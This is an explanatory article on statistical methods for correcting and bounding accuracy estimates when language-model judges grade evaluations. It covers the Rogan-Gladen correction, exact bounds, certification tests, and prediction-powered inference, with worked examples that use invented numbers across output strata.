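# Confidence guarantees for evaluations graded by language models, when the grader's reliability varies across strata or routes

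## Judges, human labels and what a confidence bound promises

To evaluate a language model, researchers give it a set of inputs, and a grader scores the outputs. For an arithmetic problem or a multiple-choice question, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare the output with a known answer. An essay or a customer-service conversation needs a reader, which is now often another language model, called a large language model (LLM) judge.

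An LLM judge can grade every output at little cost, but it makes mistakes. Evaluators therefore ask people to grade a small sample of the outputs, count the judge's mistakes on that sample, and correct the score. It is harder to determine statistically how far to trust the corrected score when the judge's error rates vary. A judge may be reliable on short factual answers and poor on long ones, or an evaluator may send different items to different judges. The overall score can then look right while the score for one kind of item is badly wrong.

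### Why people still check the judge

Human grading is slow and expensive, especially when experts do it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested several ways of prompting a judge on tasks that included student essays and biology questions. In several cases their best judge matched or beat a small pilot group of nonexpert human graders, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. They still treat expert grading as the gold standard and note that judges' scores have tracked expert opinion poorly in specialised fields.

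The case for using language models as judges goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 compared pairs of chatbot answers and agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. The researchers also recorded how judges fail. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. When they padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of each answer's own list, two of the three judges each preferred the padded version 21 times. On maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

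Those models are old now, and newer judges do better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that on LLMBar, a test set for judges, changing the order of the answers flips 32.0% of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and still flips between 11.7% and 14.7% from several MiniMax models.

Errors like these can change a conclusion. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a hypothetical student who uses a judge that rewards length to test a plain-writing feature that shortens text. The judge's scores show no measurable effect, but after a correction based on a sample of human labels, the feature turns out to help. The judge is still biased, but the labels show how it errs. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from an international network of government bodies that work on AI measurement,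 tells evaluators to validate judges against human judgements on a representative sample. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, lists the need to calibrate against human graders as a weakness of model-based grading.

### The quantities involved

The simplest setting is pass or fail. A human label is the grade that a person gives an output, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take it as the truth, on the assumption that human graders agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule. The evaluation then has these parts:

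- The true accuracy, θ, is the share of outputs that humans would pass.
- The raw score, p, is the share of outputs that the judge passes.
- The sensitivity, s, is the probability that the judge passes a truly good output.
- The false-positive rate, f, is the probability that the judge passes a truly bad output. Many papers report the specificity instead, which is 1 − f.
- Youden's J is s − f, the judge's power to tell good outputs from bad.
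- The calibration set is the group of items that carry both a human label and a judge verdict. It is where evaluators measure s and f.

Some judges compare two answers instead of passing or failing one. The same algebra applies, with θ as the share of comparisons in which humans would prefer a given model's answer.

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge with a J of 0 passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) traces the index to papers from 1884 and 1950 and measures it on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam for language models. The estimates ranged from 0.094, for Mistral Large grading Gemma 3 12B's biology answers, to 0.671, for Gemma 4 31B grading Qwen 2.5 7B's maths answers.

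Agreement with humans is a much weaker measure, though people quote it more often. If most outputs are good, a judge that passes nearly everything will agree with humans nearly all the time. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers correctly 84% of the time. But GPT-5.5 got about 80.5% of the questions right, so a rule that passed every answer would have done almost as well.

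Error rates can also differ between kinds of items. Strata are non-overlapping groups of items, defined for example by subject, length or language. Stratum k has weight w_k, its share of all items, and true accuracy θ_k. Overall accuracy is the weighted average, θ = Σ w_k θ_k, and raw scores combine in the same way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results are most likely to go wrong when a judge grades some parts of the test set better than others.

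Routing also creates groups. In judge routing, a rule sends each item to one judge, a stronger judge, a human or nobody, so s and f depend on the route. In model routing, a rule sends each user's query to one of several models. Here θ depends on the route, and s and f may too, since the same judge can be better at grading one model than another. Fiedler found this with Mistral Large, whose J on biology was 0.382 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.094 when it graded Gemma 3 12B.

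### Why the raw score is biased

A share θ of the outputs is good, and the judge passes a fraction s of those. The remaining 1 − θ is bad, and the judge passes a fraction f of those. Adding the two gives the expected raw score:

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Subtracting θ from both sides gives the bias in one line:

p − θ = f(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ

The term f(1 − θ) is the expected share of outputs that are bad but pass, and (1 − s)θ is the expected share that are good but fail. They cancel only when θ = f / (f + 1 − s). The expected raw score is too high when θ is below that value and too low when θ is above it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with s = 0.90 and f = 0.30, for which the terms cancel at θ = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. With that judge, a model whose true accuracy is 0.50 gets an expected raw score of 0.60, and a perfect model gets 0.90. Grading more outputs does not remove this bias,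 because the average converges to p rather than θ.

The identity can also be written p = f + Jθ, so a weak judge shrinks the measured change in accuracy over time. If true accuracy rises by ten points, the raw score rises by only 10J points.

### An example with three strata

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an assistant's outputs fall into three strata: short factual answers, long answers, and agent tasks, in which the assistant uses software tools to carry out a job over many steps. An evaluator has 300 human labels and splits them among the strata in proportion to their weights.

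| Stratum | Weight | True accuracy θ | s | f | J | Raw score p | p − θ | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.9075 | −0.0425 | 210 |
| Long answers | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.78 | −0.02 | 75 |
| Agent tasks | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.775 | +0.275 | 15 |
| Overall | 1.00 | 0.89 | | | | 0.869 | −0.021 | 300 |

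The overall raw score is only about two points too low, but the raw score for agent tasks is 27.5 points too high. This error is hard to see in the overall score because agent tasks make up a twentieth of the outputs and the judge is slightly too harsh on everything else. Agent tasks have about the same raw score as long answers, even though half of the agent tasks fail.

A false-positive rate as high as 0.70 could arise when a judge can't see whether the agent completed its task. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end of its transcript that the flight is booked. Success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database, which a judge that reads only the transcript can't check.

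The weak judge also understates progress. If the developer raised the true accuracy on agent tasks from 0.50 to 0.70, the raw score would rise only from 0.775 to 0.805. Overall agreement with humans would not reveal this weakness either. It is 0.907 across the three strata, but a judge that passed everything would reach 0.89.

Only bad outputs carry information about f, so most of the 300 labels don't help estimate it. The evaluator can expect ten or eleven bad outputs among the short answers, 15 among the long answers, and seven or eight among the agent tasks.

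### Two meanings of "calibration"

Calibrating a judge with a calibration set means measuring its error rates against human labels. Machine-learning papers also call a model well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Choi and colleagues use both senses in one paper. All eight models they tested on MMMU-Pro, an exam with images, were overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5 was off by 10.1 percentage points on average, and the largest gap was 59.6 points.

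Success at one is little evidence of success at the other. In the invented example, a judge that passes every output and reports 89% confidence each time has a confidence that exactly matches its hit rate, but its J is 0. Conversely, an evaluator can measure s and f for a judge that never states a confidence.

### What a 95% bound guarantees

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over repeated samples, produces intervals containing the true value θ at least 95% of the time. That long-run frequency is the procedure's interval coverage. (Papers on judges that may abstain use "coverage" for the share of items the judge decides, which is better called the acceptance rate.) Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people commonly misread a 95% confidence interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true value. An interval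 with that property is a Bayesian credible interval, which needs a prior distribution for θ.

Evaluators often need a bound on only one side. A lower bound L with error probability δ is a number computed from the sample that exceeds the true value in at most a fraction δ of repeated samples. A certificate is such a bound stated with its δ and its assumptions, for example that the evaluator chose the labelled items at random.

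Ordinary error bars around a raw score are for p, not for the true accuracy. With 500 judged agent tasks and a raw score of 0.775, a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.74 to 0.81, well above the true accuracy of 0.50. The same thing happens with real judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), by Chen, Lu and colleagues, computed 90% intervals around raw win rates over 1,000 random splits of the data. When GPT-5.2 judged Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, its errors happened to cancel and the intervals almost always contained the true win rate, but when GPT-4o-mini judged the same model, they never did. An evaluator who sees only the judge's verdicts cannot tell whether its errors cancel.

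### The exact bound for a proportion

The usual error bar for a proportion is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of large samples are roughly normally distributed. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that these nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula can fail completely when there are very few questions. If a model passes 15 out of 15, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width.

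The Clopper-Pearson bound, from 1934, avoids the approximation. Suppose x of n randomly chosen outputs pass. The lower bound L is the pass rate θ at which x or more passes would have probability δ. Software can compute it as the δ-quantile of a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution, or 0 if x = 0. The upper bound is the (1 − δ)-quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x), or 1 if x = n. A two-sided interval uses δ/2 on each side. For 15 passes out of 15, the 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/15), or 0.819.

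*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives a short proof that the lower bound L is valid at every sample size. Let x* be the smallest number of passes for which the probability of getting that many or more, under the true θ, is below δ. L exceeds θ exactly when the count reaches x*, which by definition has probability below δ. Because counts are whole numbers, the actual error rate is usually below δ, so the bound is somewhat lower than it needs to be.

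For this reason Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is an improved approximation. Their advice suits routine error bars. But their simulations average over many values of θ, and an interval with good average coverage can have too little coverage at particular values. A certificate has to hold for every value of θ, which justifies using a wider interval.

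Suppose that humans pass 200 of the 210 short answers in the example, 60 of the 75 long answers and 8 of the 15 agent tasks, about as expected from the true accuracies. The one-sided 95% lower bounds from the labels alone are 0.920, 0.708 and 0.300. The two-sided interval for agent tasks runs from 0.266 to 0.787, so the 15 pass-or-fail labels on their own cannot rule out the judge's inflated raw score of 0.775.

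### One bound or several

Each of those three lower bounds is wrong in at most 5% of samples. Because the samples are independent, all three hold together with probability at least 0.95³, or about 0.857. With 20 strata, that guarantee would fall to about 0.36.

Simultaneous bounds are all true together with probability at least 1 − δ, which generally requires making each one more conservative. An evaluator who reports only the overall score needs just one bound. An evaluator who plans to look through the strata and report the worst needs simultaneous bounds, because choosing the stratum that looks worst also favors strata with unlucky samples.

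## Correcting the raw score with the judge's measured error rates

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate can work back from the raw score to the true accuracy. Solving p = f + Jθ for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on disease screening. There, p is the share of people who test positive and θ is the share who have the disease. For the agent tasks in the example, the formula gives (0.775 − 0.70) / 0.15 = 0.50, which is the true accuracy.

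In practice, the evaluator has to use estimates of s and f from the calibration set. The formula also works only if J is above 0.

### What the correction assumes

Lee and colleagues, who apply the formula to LLM judges, assume that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the output is good. Under this assumption, s and f are the same in the calibration set as in the outputs under evaluation.

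Taken literally, this assumption is false for many judges, because length and style also affect their verdicts. But the formula still gives the right overall accuracy if the evaluator draws the calibration set at random from the outputs under evaluation, because the measured s and f then average over the same mix of outputs as the raw score. The formula can give the wrong accuracy when the evaluator applies those averages to a single stratum, or uses rates measured on another model's outputs.

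The calibration set can differ in accuracy from the outputs under evaluation, because the evaluator measures s only on good outputs and f only on bad ones. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set with a true accuracy of 0.50 and calibration sets with accuracies from 0.25 to 0.75. The corrected score stayed unbiased throughout, unlike the plain average of the human labels and prediction-powered inference, which is another way to combine human and judge grades.

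### Where the uncertainty comes from

The formula has three estimated inputs, each with its own sampling error. A small error in p changes the corrected accuracy by 1/J times that error. For an error in f the multiplier is −(1 − θ)/J, and for an error in s it is −θ/J. The three errors are independent, so their variances add up:

Var ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of outputs behind the raw score, m₀ is the number of bad outputs in the calibration set, and m₁ is the number of good ones. The first term shrinks as the judge grades more outputs, which costs little. The other two shrink only with more human labels. All three terms are divided by J².

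Suppose the judge in the example has graded 10,000 outputs, including 500 agent tasks, and the human labels are the same as before, with 200 passes out of 210, 60 out of 75 and 8 out of 15. The table compares the standard error of the corrected score with that of the estimate from human labels alone, which is the plain share of labelled outputs that humans passed.

| Stratum | J | 1/J² | Standard error, corrected score | Standard error, human labels alone |
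|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.85 | 1.4 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| Long answers | 0.60 | 2.8 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Agent tasks | 0.15 | 44 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

A standard error of 0.73 is too large to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1. Even an unlimited number of judged agent tasks would reduce it only to 0.71, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 15 labels.

The corrected score also does worse than the human labels alone in the other two strata, even though the judge is quite good on short answers. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction wins. With unlimited judge verdicts and a large calibration set, it has the smaller variance when

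θ(1 − θ) > [ θ s(1 − s) + (1 − θ) f(1 − f) ] / J²

If the judge's sensitivity equals its specificity, J must exceed about 0.71 at a true accuracy of 0.50, and about 0.86 at a true accuracy of 0.90. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges tested met this condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction can still be worth using with a weaker judge if the human labels come from an older or deliberately unbalanced set, because their plain average would then estimate the wrong quantity.

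With few labels, the corrected score can also change greatly when a single verdict changes. Suppose the judge passes 7 of the 8 good agent tasks in the calibration set. If it also passes 4 of the 7 bad ones, the corrected accuracy is 0.67. With 5 bad tasks passed, it is 0.38, and with 6, it is −4.6.

### The interval of Lee and colleagues

A confidence interval for the corrected score has to include all three sources of error and cope with small counts. Lee and colleagues use one that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014. For a 95% interval, with z = 1.96, the evaluator does the following:

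1. Add pseudo-counts, which are imaginary observations that pull extreme estimates towards the middle. The raw score gets z²/2, or about two, extra passes and as many extra failures. The judge's record on good outputs gets one extra pass and one extra failure, and so does its record on bad outputs.
2. Recompute p, s and f from the enlarged counts and put them into the Rogan-Gladen formula.
3. Shift the result by 2z² [ θ s(1 − s)/(m₁ + 2) − (1 − θ) f(1 − f)/(m₀ + 2) ], a small correction for the error in s and f.
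4. Add and subtract z times the square root of the variance, using the adjusted values and enlarged counts.
5. Cut the interval off at 0 and 1.

For the long answers, suppose the judge passes 54 of the 60 good ones in the calibration set and 5 of the 15 bad ones. The pseudo-counts change s from 0.900 to 55/62 = 0.887 and f from 0.333 to 6/17 = 0.353. They barely change the raw score of 0.78 because it is based on 2,500 outputs. The formula then gives 0.799, the shift lowers this to 0.788, and the interval runs from 0.64 to 0.94. The usual interval from the 75 human labels alone is narrower, from 0.71 to 0.89.

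On agent tasks, the judge passed 7 of 8 good outputs and 5 of 7 bad ones, so the interval extends well below 0 and well above 1 before it is cut off at those limits. The evaluator therefore reports an interval from 0 to 1, which accurately reflects how little information the judge adds.

In simulations with s = 0.9, f = 0.3, 1,000 judged outputs and 200 human labels, the interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at all 21 accuracies tested. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the judge's errors cancelled. The researchers also tested the method on the win rates of six chatbots, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge and a tenth of the human-labelled comparisons as the calibration set. Coverage over 100 random splits was between 95% and 99%, but the intervals were between 0.178 and 0.267 wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar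 quality.

Lee and colleagues give one planning figure, about 200 calibration labels for an interval shorter than 0.1 when specificity is 0.7, sensitivity is 0.9 and the raw score is 0.3. This figure is a poor guide to other cases because a raw score of 0.3 equals the judge's false-positive rate, so the corrected accuracy is 0 and the cut-off at 0 removes the lower half of the interval. The figure also looks too low if it means the total number of labels. With unlimited judge verdicts, their formula gives a length of 0.13 for 100 good and 100 bad outputs, and 0.096 for 200 of each. At a raw score of 0.78, like that of the long answers, the same two calibration sets give lengths of 0.18 and 0.12.

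### Certification as a test

Often the evaluator only needs to know whether a model's true failure rate, 1 − θ, is below some limit α. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis test. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above α, and the evaluator certifies the model only if the data make that assumption implausible. The test should have at most a 5% chance of certifying a model that breaks the limit. Its power is the probability that it certifies a model that meets the limit.

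The evaluator first translates the limit into the judge's terms. If a model fails on exactly a share α of its outputs, the judge fails a share

α′ = (1 − s) + Jα

of them. For long answers and a limit of 30%, α′ is 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.28. As long as J is positive, the true failure rate is below 0.30 exactly when the judge's expected failure rate is below 0.28.

Sampling error calls for a safety margin, so the evaluator certifies the model only if the judge's observed failure rate is below

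α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α² f(1 − f)/m₀ + (1 − α)² s(1 − s)/m₁ ]

1.645 is the 95% quantile of the normal distribution. The terms under the square root account for the same three sources of error as before, assuming the model is exactly at the limit. With fewer calibration labels, the last two terms grow and the threshold drops.

For the long answers the threshold is 0.205. The true failure rate is 0.20, which is within the limit, but the judge is expected to report a rate of 0.22, so the test will usually fail to certify. Its power is about 37% by the normal approximation. An evaluator who knew s and f exactly could drop the last two terms, which would raise the threshold to 0.265 and the power to nearly 100%. Feng and colleagues call the power lost by having to estimate the judge's error rates the oracle gap, and they prove that more judge verdicts cannot close it. A test that used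 only the 75 human labels would have a power of about 61%.

They also derive the condition under which their test beats human labels alone. At the limit itself, this condition is the same as Lee and colleagues' condition for the variance. As the model improves, the condition gets harder to meet and requires a better judge.

### What the finite-sample claim rests on

Feng and colleagues say that their test controls false certification in finite samples, but their theorem only bounds the error by 5% plus terms that shrink in inverse proportion to the square roots of the sample sizes. It gives no constants for those terms, so at any particular sample size the bound exceeds 5% by an unknown amount. The proof uses the Berry-Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of an average can be from a normal distribution.

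The extra amount can matter even with a very good judge. Suppose the judge never fails a good output and misses 10% of the bad ones, and the calibration set contains 20 bad outputs. In about 12% of samples (0.9²⁰), the judge will catch all 20. The estimate of f is then 0, the calibration terms vanish, and the evaluator treats the judge as perfect. With a limit of 25% and 10,000 verdicts, the threshold is 0.243. A model exactly at the limit has an expected judge failure rate of only 0.225, so in those samples the test will almost certainly certify it, making the actual error rate at least 12% rather than the nominal 5%.

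The pseudo-counts in Lee and colleagues' interval prevent an estimated variance of zero, but the threshold here has no pseudo-counts, so its estimated variance can be zero. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may lose precision with fewer than five calibration labels or with rare failures, and they suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds for those cases. The problem can also occur in larger samples, since the case above has 20 bad outputs. An evaluator who wants a certificate in the strict sense should use exact bounds.

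One of their own examples shows how a small calibration set can mislead. A toxicity classifier had a true error rate of 41%, against a limit of 30%. In a sample of 25 human labels, the judge caught all eight of the classifier's errors but also flagged more than half of its correct answers. These measured rates raised the translated limit to 67.0%, far above the judge's observed failure rate of 44.7%, so the test certified the classifier. A test using only the 25 human labels would not have certified it, because their failure rate of 32% was above the original limit.

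### How the test performed

Feng and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each setting. Two of their datasets, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, contain toxic comments and tweets. Two small language models classified the texts, and larger ones judged whether the classifications were right. On these datasets, the test kept false certification at the 5% level. It had considerably more power than a test using human labels alone when the judge was capable or the classifier was weak.

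The third dataset, SafeRLHF, has human safety labels for answers by an older model, Alpaca-7B. The judges were versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters. When the judge was reliable, the test again had considerably more power than one using human labels alone. On all three datasets, it had less power than the version given the exact values of s and f.

In a simulation with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, the test lost power as the judge became harsher. The researchers fixed the judge's chance of catching a bad output at 95% and raised the share of good outputs that it wrongly failed. False certification stayed below 5%, but once the judge wrongly failed half of the good outputs (J = 0.45), the test did no better than human labels alone.

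Combining two prompts and failing an output only when both verdicts were negative improved the judge on Jigsaw. Evaluators who compare prompts or judges need separate labels for the comparison. If they pick the judge that looks best on the calibration set and then reuse that set for the test, the rate of false certification rises unless they correct for the number of judges tried.

### Maximum likelihood with limits on the judge

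The Rogan-Gladen formula uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. The labels also show how often humans passed the outputs, but the formula doesn't use that information. As a result, the corrected score can be less precise than a pass rate calculated from the human labels alone.

Maximum likelihood uses both kinds of information. A labelled output has four possible results: good and passes, with probability θs; good and fails, θ(1 − s); bad and passes, (1 − θ)f; or bad and fails, (1 − θ)(1 − f). An output with only a judge verdict passes with probability f + Jθ and fails otherwise. The evaluator multiplies the probabilities of all the observed results and finds the θ, s and f that maximize the product.

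*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* gives the variance of this estimate for large samples. With m human labels and n further judge verdicts, it is

θ(1 − θ)/m × [ 1 − ρ² n/(n + m) ], where ρ² = J² θ(1 − θ) / [ p(1 − p) ]

The first factor is the variance from human labels alone, and ρ² is the squared correlation between human and judge grades. The second factor is never above 1, so in large samples using the judge can't make the estimate less precise. This advantage requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of those under evaluation, a condition the Rogan-Gladen formula does not need.

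In the example, ρ² is 0.41 for short answers, 0.34 for long answers and 0.03 for agent tasks. The standard errors are about 0.012, 0.038 and 0.127, all smaller than with human labels alone. The gain for agent tasks is tiny, because 500 verdicts from a judge with a J of 0.15 add about as much information as half of one extra human label.

The paper's main proposal, constrained maximum likelihood, restricts the search to values of s and f within set limits. These limits rule out implausible error rates, which an unrestricted search can settle on when there are few human labels. The limits could come from outside knowledge, such as the judge's record on similar tasks, but in the paper's experiments the researchers computed them from the same human labels, as 75% credible intervals. For example, if the judge had passed 5 of 7 bad agent tasks, the search would consider values of f from about 0.48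 to 0.84.

A 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time, so the intervals for s and f both contain the true values in only a little over half of samples. The researchers accept some bias in exchange for lower variance. Constrained maximum likelihood reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% on Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, compared with other methods that did not use strata. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

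The stratified version gives each stratum its own θ_k, s and f, with separate limits, and combines the results as Σ w_k θ_k. The researchers formed three equal-sized strata from a confidence score derived from the judge's logits, the numerical scores a language model gives its possible outputs. Mean squared error fell by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and by more than 30% on SafeRLHF with few labels. Those figures also depend on placing more of the human labels in the strata where the judge seemed less certain. When the researchers divided the labels in proportion to the weights w_k, the advantage on Jigsaw was smaller. In a simulation, three strata were not consistently better than two.

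The paper measures average error and gives no confidence interval for θ, so none of this yields a certificate. Its theory covers fixed values of s and f, but not the case where the evaluator computes the limits from the same labels that enter the likelihood.

### When the limits are wrong

For fixed values of s and f that are slightly wrong, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* derives a bias that stays however much data the evaluator collects. In the notation used here it is approximately

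−[ θ δ_s + (1 − θ) δ_f ] / J × nρ²/(m + nρ²)

where δ_s and δ_f are the assumed values minus the true ones. The first part is the error that the Rogan-Gladen formula would make with the same wrong values, and J is again in the denominator. The second part is the weight that the estimate gives to the judge-only verdicts. When most outputs are good, a mistake about s does more damage than an equal mistake about f.

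Suppose an evaluator fixes f for agent tasks at 0.60 when it is really 0.70, but gets s right. If the numbers of labels and verdicts both grew, with 15 labels for every 500 verdicts, the estimate would settle at about 0.64 instead of 0.50. If only the number of verdicts grew, the estimate would move towards 0.70.

Slightly wrong limits can still reduce the average error when labels are scarce, because the reduction in variance outweighs the bias. With enough data, the bias dominates. Such limits are therefore a poor choice for a certificate, since more data narrows the interval around the wrong value.

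Feng and colleagues tried a similar idea in their test, restricting the estimates of s and f to ranges that the evaluator supplies. This increased power, most of all with fewer than 50 labels, but they warn that false certification can exceed 5% if the true rates lie outside those ranges. For example, if an evaluator of the long answers takes s to be exactly 0.85 when it is 0.90, and uses the correct f, the translated limit for a 30% failure rate becomes 0.315 instead of 0.28. With 2,500 verdicts and no margin for calibration error, the test would then certify a model exactly at the limit about 99% of the time.

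## Prediction-powered estimates, pooled and stratified

The Rogan-Gladen formula uses two error rates, one for good outputs and one for bad ones. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) replaces these with a single number, the average gap between the human grade and the judge's grade on the labelled outputs. Statisticians had long used the same calculation, called the "difference estimate", before machine-learning researchers adopted it as PPI in 2023.

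### Adding the average gap

The evaluator starts from the judge's pass rate on many outputs and adds the gap measured on a few:

θ̂ = p + (h − p_c)

θ̂ is the estimate of the true accuracy, p is the raw score on the outputs that have only a judge verdict, and h and p_c are the shares of the calibration set that humans and the judge pass. For the long answers in the example, the raw score is 0.78. Humans passed 60 of the 75 labelled answers and the judge passed 59, so the estimate is 0.78 + 0.800 − 0.787 = 0.793.

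If the evaluator picked the labelled outputs at random, p and p_c have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and leave the expected value of h, which is θ. The estimate is therefore unbiased whatever errors the judge makes, and the same arithmetic works for scores on a scale. A calibration set from another source breaks the cancellation, which is why PPI was biased in the simulations of Lee and colleagues.

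*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gain from PPI with invented data. The true accuracy is 0.733, and 100 human labels give a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 0.82. The interval from 5,000 judge verdicts is much narrower, but it surrounds the judge's pass rate of 0.70 and nearly excludes the true value. The PPI interval contains the true value and is much narrower than the one from human labels alone.

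PPI does not always help, however. With m human labels and n further judge verdicts, its variance is

p(1 − p)/n + [ disagreement rate − (p − θ)² ]/m

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the gap on a single output. With many verdicts, PPI is more precise than the human labels alone only if this variance is smaller than that of the human grade, θ(1 − θ). On short answers, the judge agrees with humans about 95% of the time, but humans also pass 95% of the answers. The gap therefore has a variance of 0.051, compared with 0.0475 for the human grade, so adding the judge makes the estimate slightly less precise.

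### Weighting the judge

An extension called PPI++, also from 2023, gives the judge a weight λ:

θ̂ = h + λ(p − p_c)

Setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI, and setting λ = 0 gives the human pass rate alone. The difference p − p_c shows whether the labelled sample was typical. If the judge passes a smaller share of the unlabelled outputs than of the labelled ones, the labelled ones were probably a little better than average, and the estimate should come down by an amount that depends on λ.

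The value that minimises the variance is

λ = J θ(1 − θ)/[ p(1 − p) ] × n/(n + m)

When verdicts are plentiful, the last factor is close to 1. The rest of the formula is the share of good outputs among those the judge passes, minus the share among those it fails. For short answers, 99% of those the judge passes are good, but so are 51% of those it fails, so λ is only about a half.

J appears in the numerator here, so a judge that can't tell good outputs from bad gets a weight of 0, and the estimate uses only the human labels. In the Rogan-Gladen formula J is in the denominator, so the estimate becomes extreme when the judge is weak. For the 15 labelled agent tasks, the Rogan-Gladen estimate was 0.67, 0.38 or −4.6, depending on whether the judge passed 4, 5 or 6 of the 7 bad ones. In the same three cases, the estimated weight λ is 0.38, 0.24 or 0.04, and the PPI++ estimate is 0.55, 0.53 or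 0.53.

The next table gives the standard errors for each stratum, with the true values plugged in and the same labels and verdicts as before.

| Stratum | Best λ | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | Plain PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.47 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Long answers | 0.54 | 0.046 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.038 |
| Agent tasks | 0.21 | 0.129 | 0.73 | 0.154 | 0.127 |

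Plain PPI is more precise than the human labels alone exactly when the best λ is above one half, which is true only for the long answers. For those, the λ estimated from the labelled data is 0.52, and PPI++ gives an estimate of 0.797 with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 0.87. The human labels alone give an interval from 0.71 to 0.89, and the error-rate correction gives one from 0.64 to 0.94.

### The smallest possible variance

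The PPI++ column matches the standard errors of maximum likelihood in the previous section, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* explains why. The paper uses the efficient influence function, a tool from theoretical statistics that gives the smallest large-sample variance any well-behaved estimator can reach, together with an estimator that reaches it. For pass-or-fail grades, the evaluator would do the following:

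1. Among the labelled outputs that the judge passed, compute the share that humans passed. Do the same for those the judge failed.
2. Replace every judge verdict, on labelled and unlabelled outputs alike, with the matching share.
3. Average the results.

Among the labelled long answers, humans passed 54 of the 59 that the judge passed (0.915) and 6 of the 16 that it failed (0.375). Assigning each of the 2,575 long answers the share that matches its judge grade, then averaging, gives 0.797 again. For pass-or-fail grades, this estimator is equivalent in large samples to maximum likelihood and to PPI++ with the best λ. Plain PPI has a larger variance unless the judge is perfect, and Rogan-Gladen's variance is larger still.

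The paper tests this ordering with simulated judges whose sensitivity and specificity were 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Each simulated evaluation had 2,000 outputs, and about 20, 100 or 200 of them had human labels. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ and the efficient estimator gave the shortest 90% intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. When both rates were 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++ and the efficient estimator.

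The real data were human votes from Chatbot Arena on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. A random tenth of each set of 414 to 494 comparisons served as the calibration set. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Width of 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 | close to 90% |
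| Plain PPI | 0.35–0.44 | slightly above 90% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |

The best methods were about three times as precise as Rogan-Gladen, but Rogan-Gladen is a weak baseline. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human labels alone would give a 90% interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide at these win rates. The judges, whose estimated J was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added nothing to what the human labels provided.

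### Graded scores

Many judges give a score from, for example, 0 to 100 instead of a verdict. PPI++ models the human grade as a straight-line function of this score, with slope λ. If the true relation is curved, the estimate stays unbiased but doesn't use all the information in the scores. The efficient estimator replaces the line with a curve that predicts the human grade from the judge's score.

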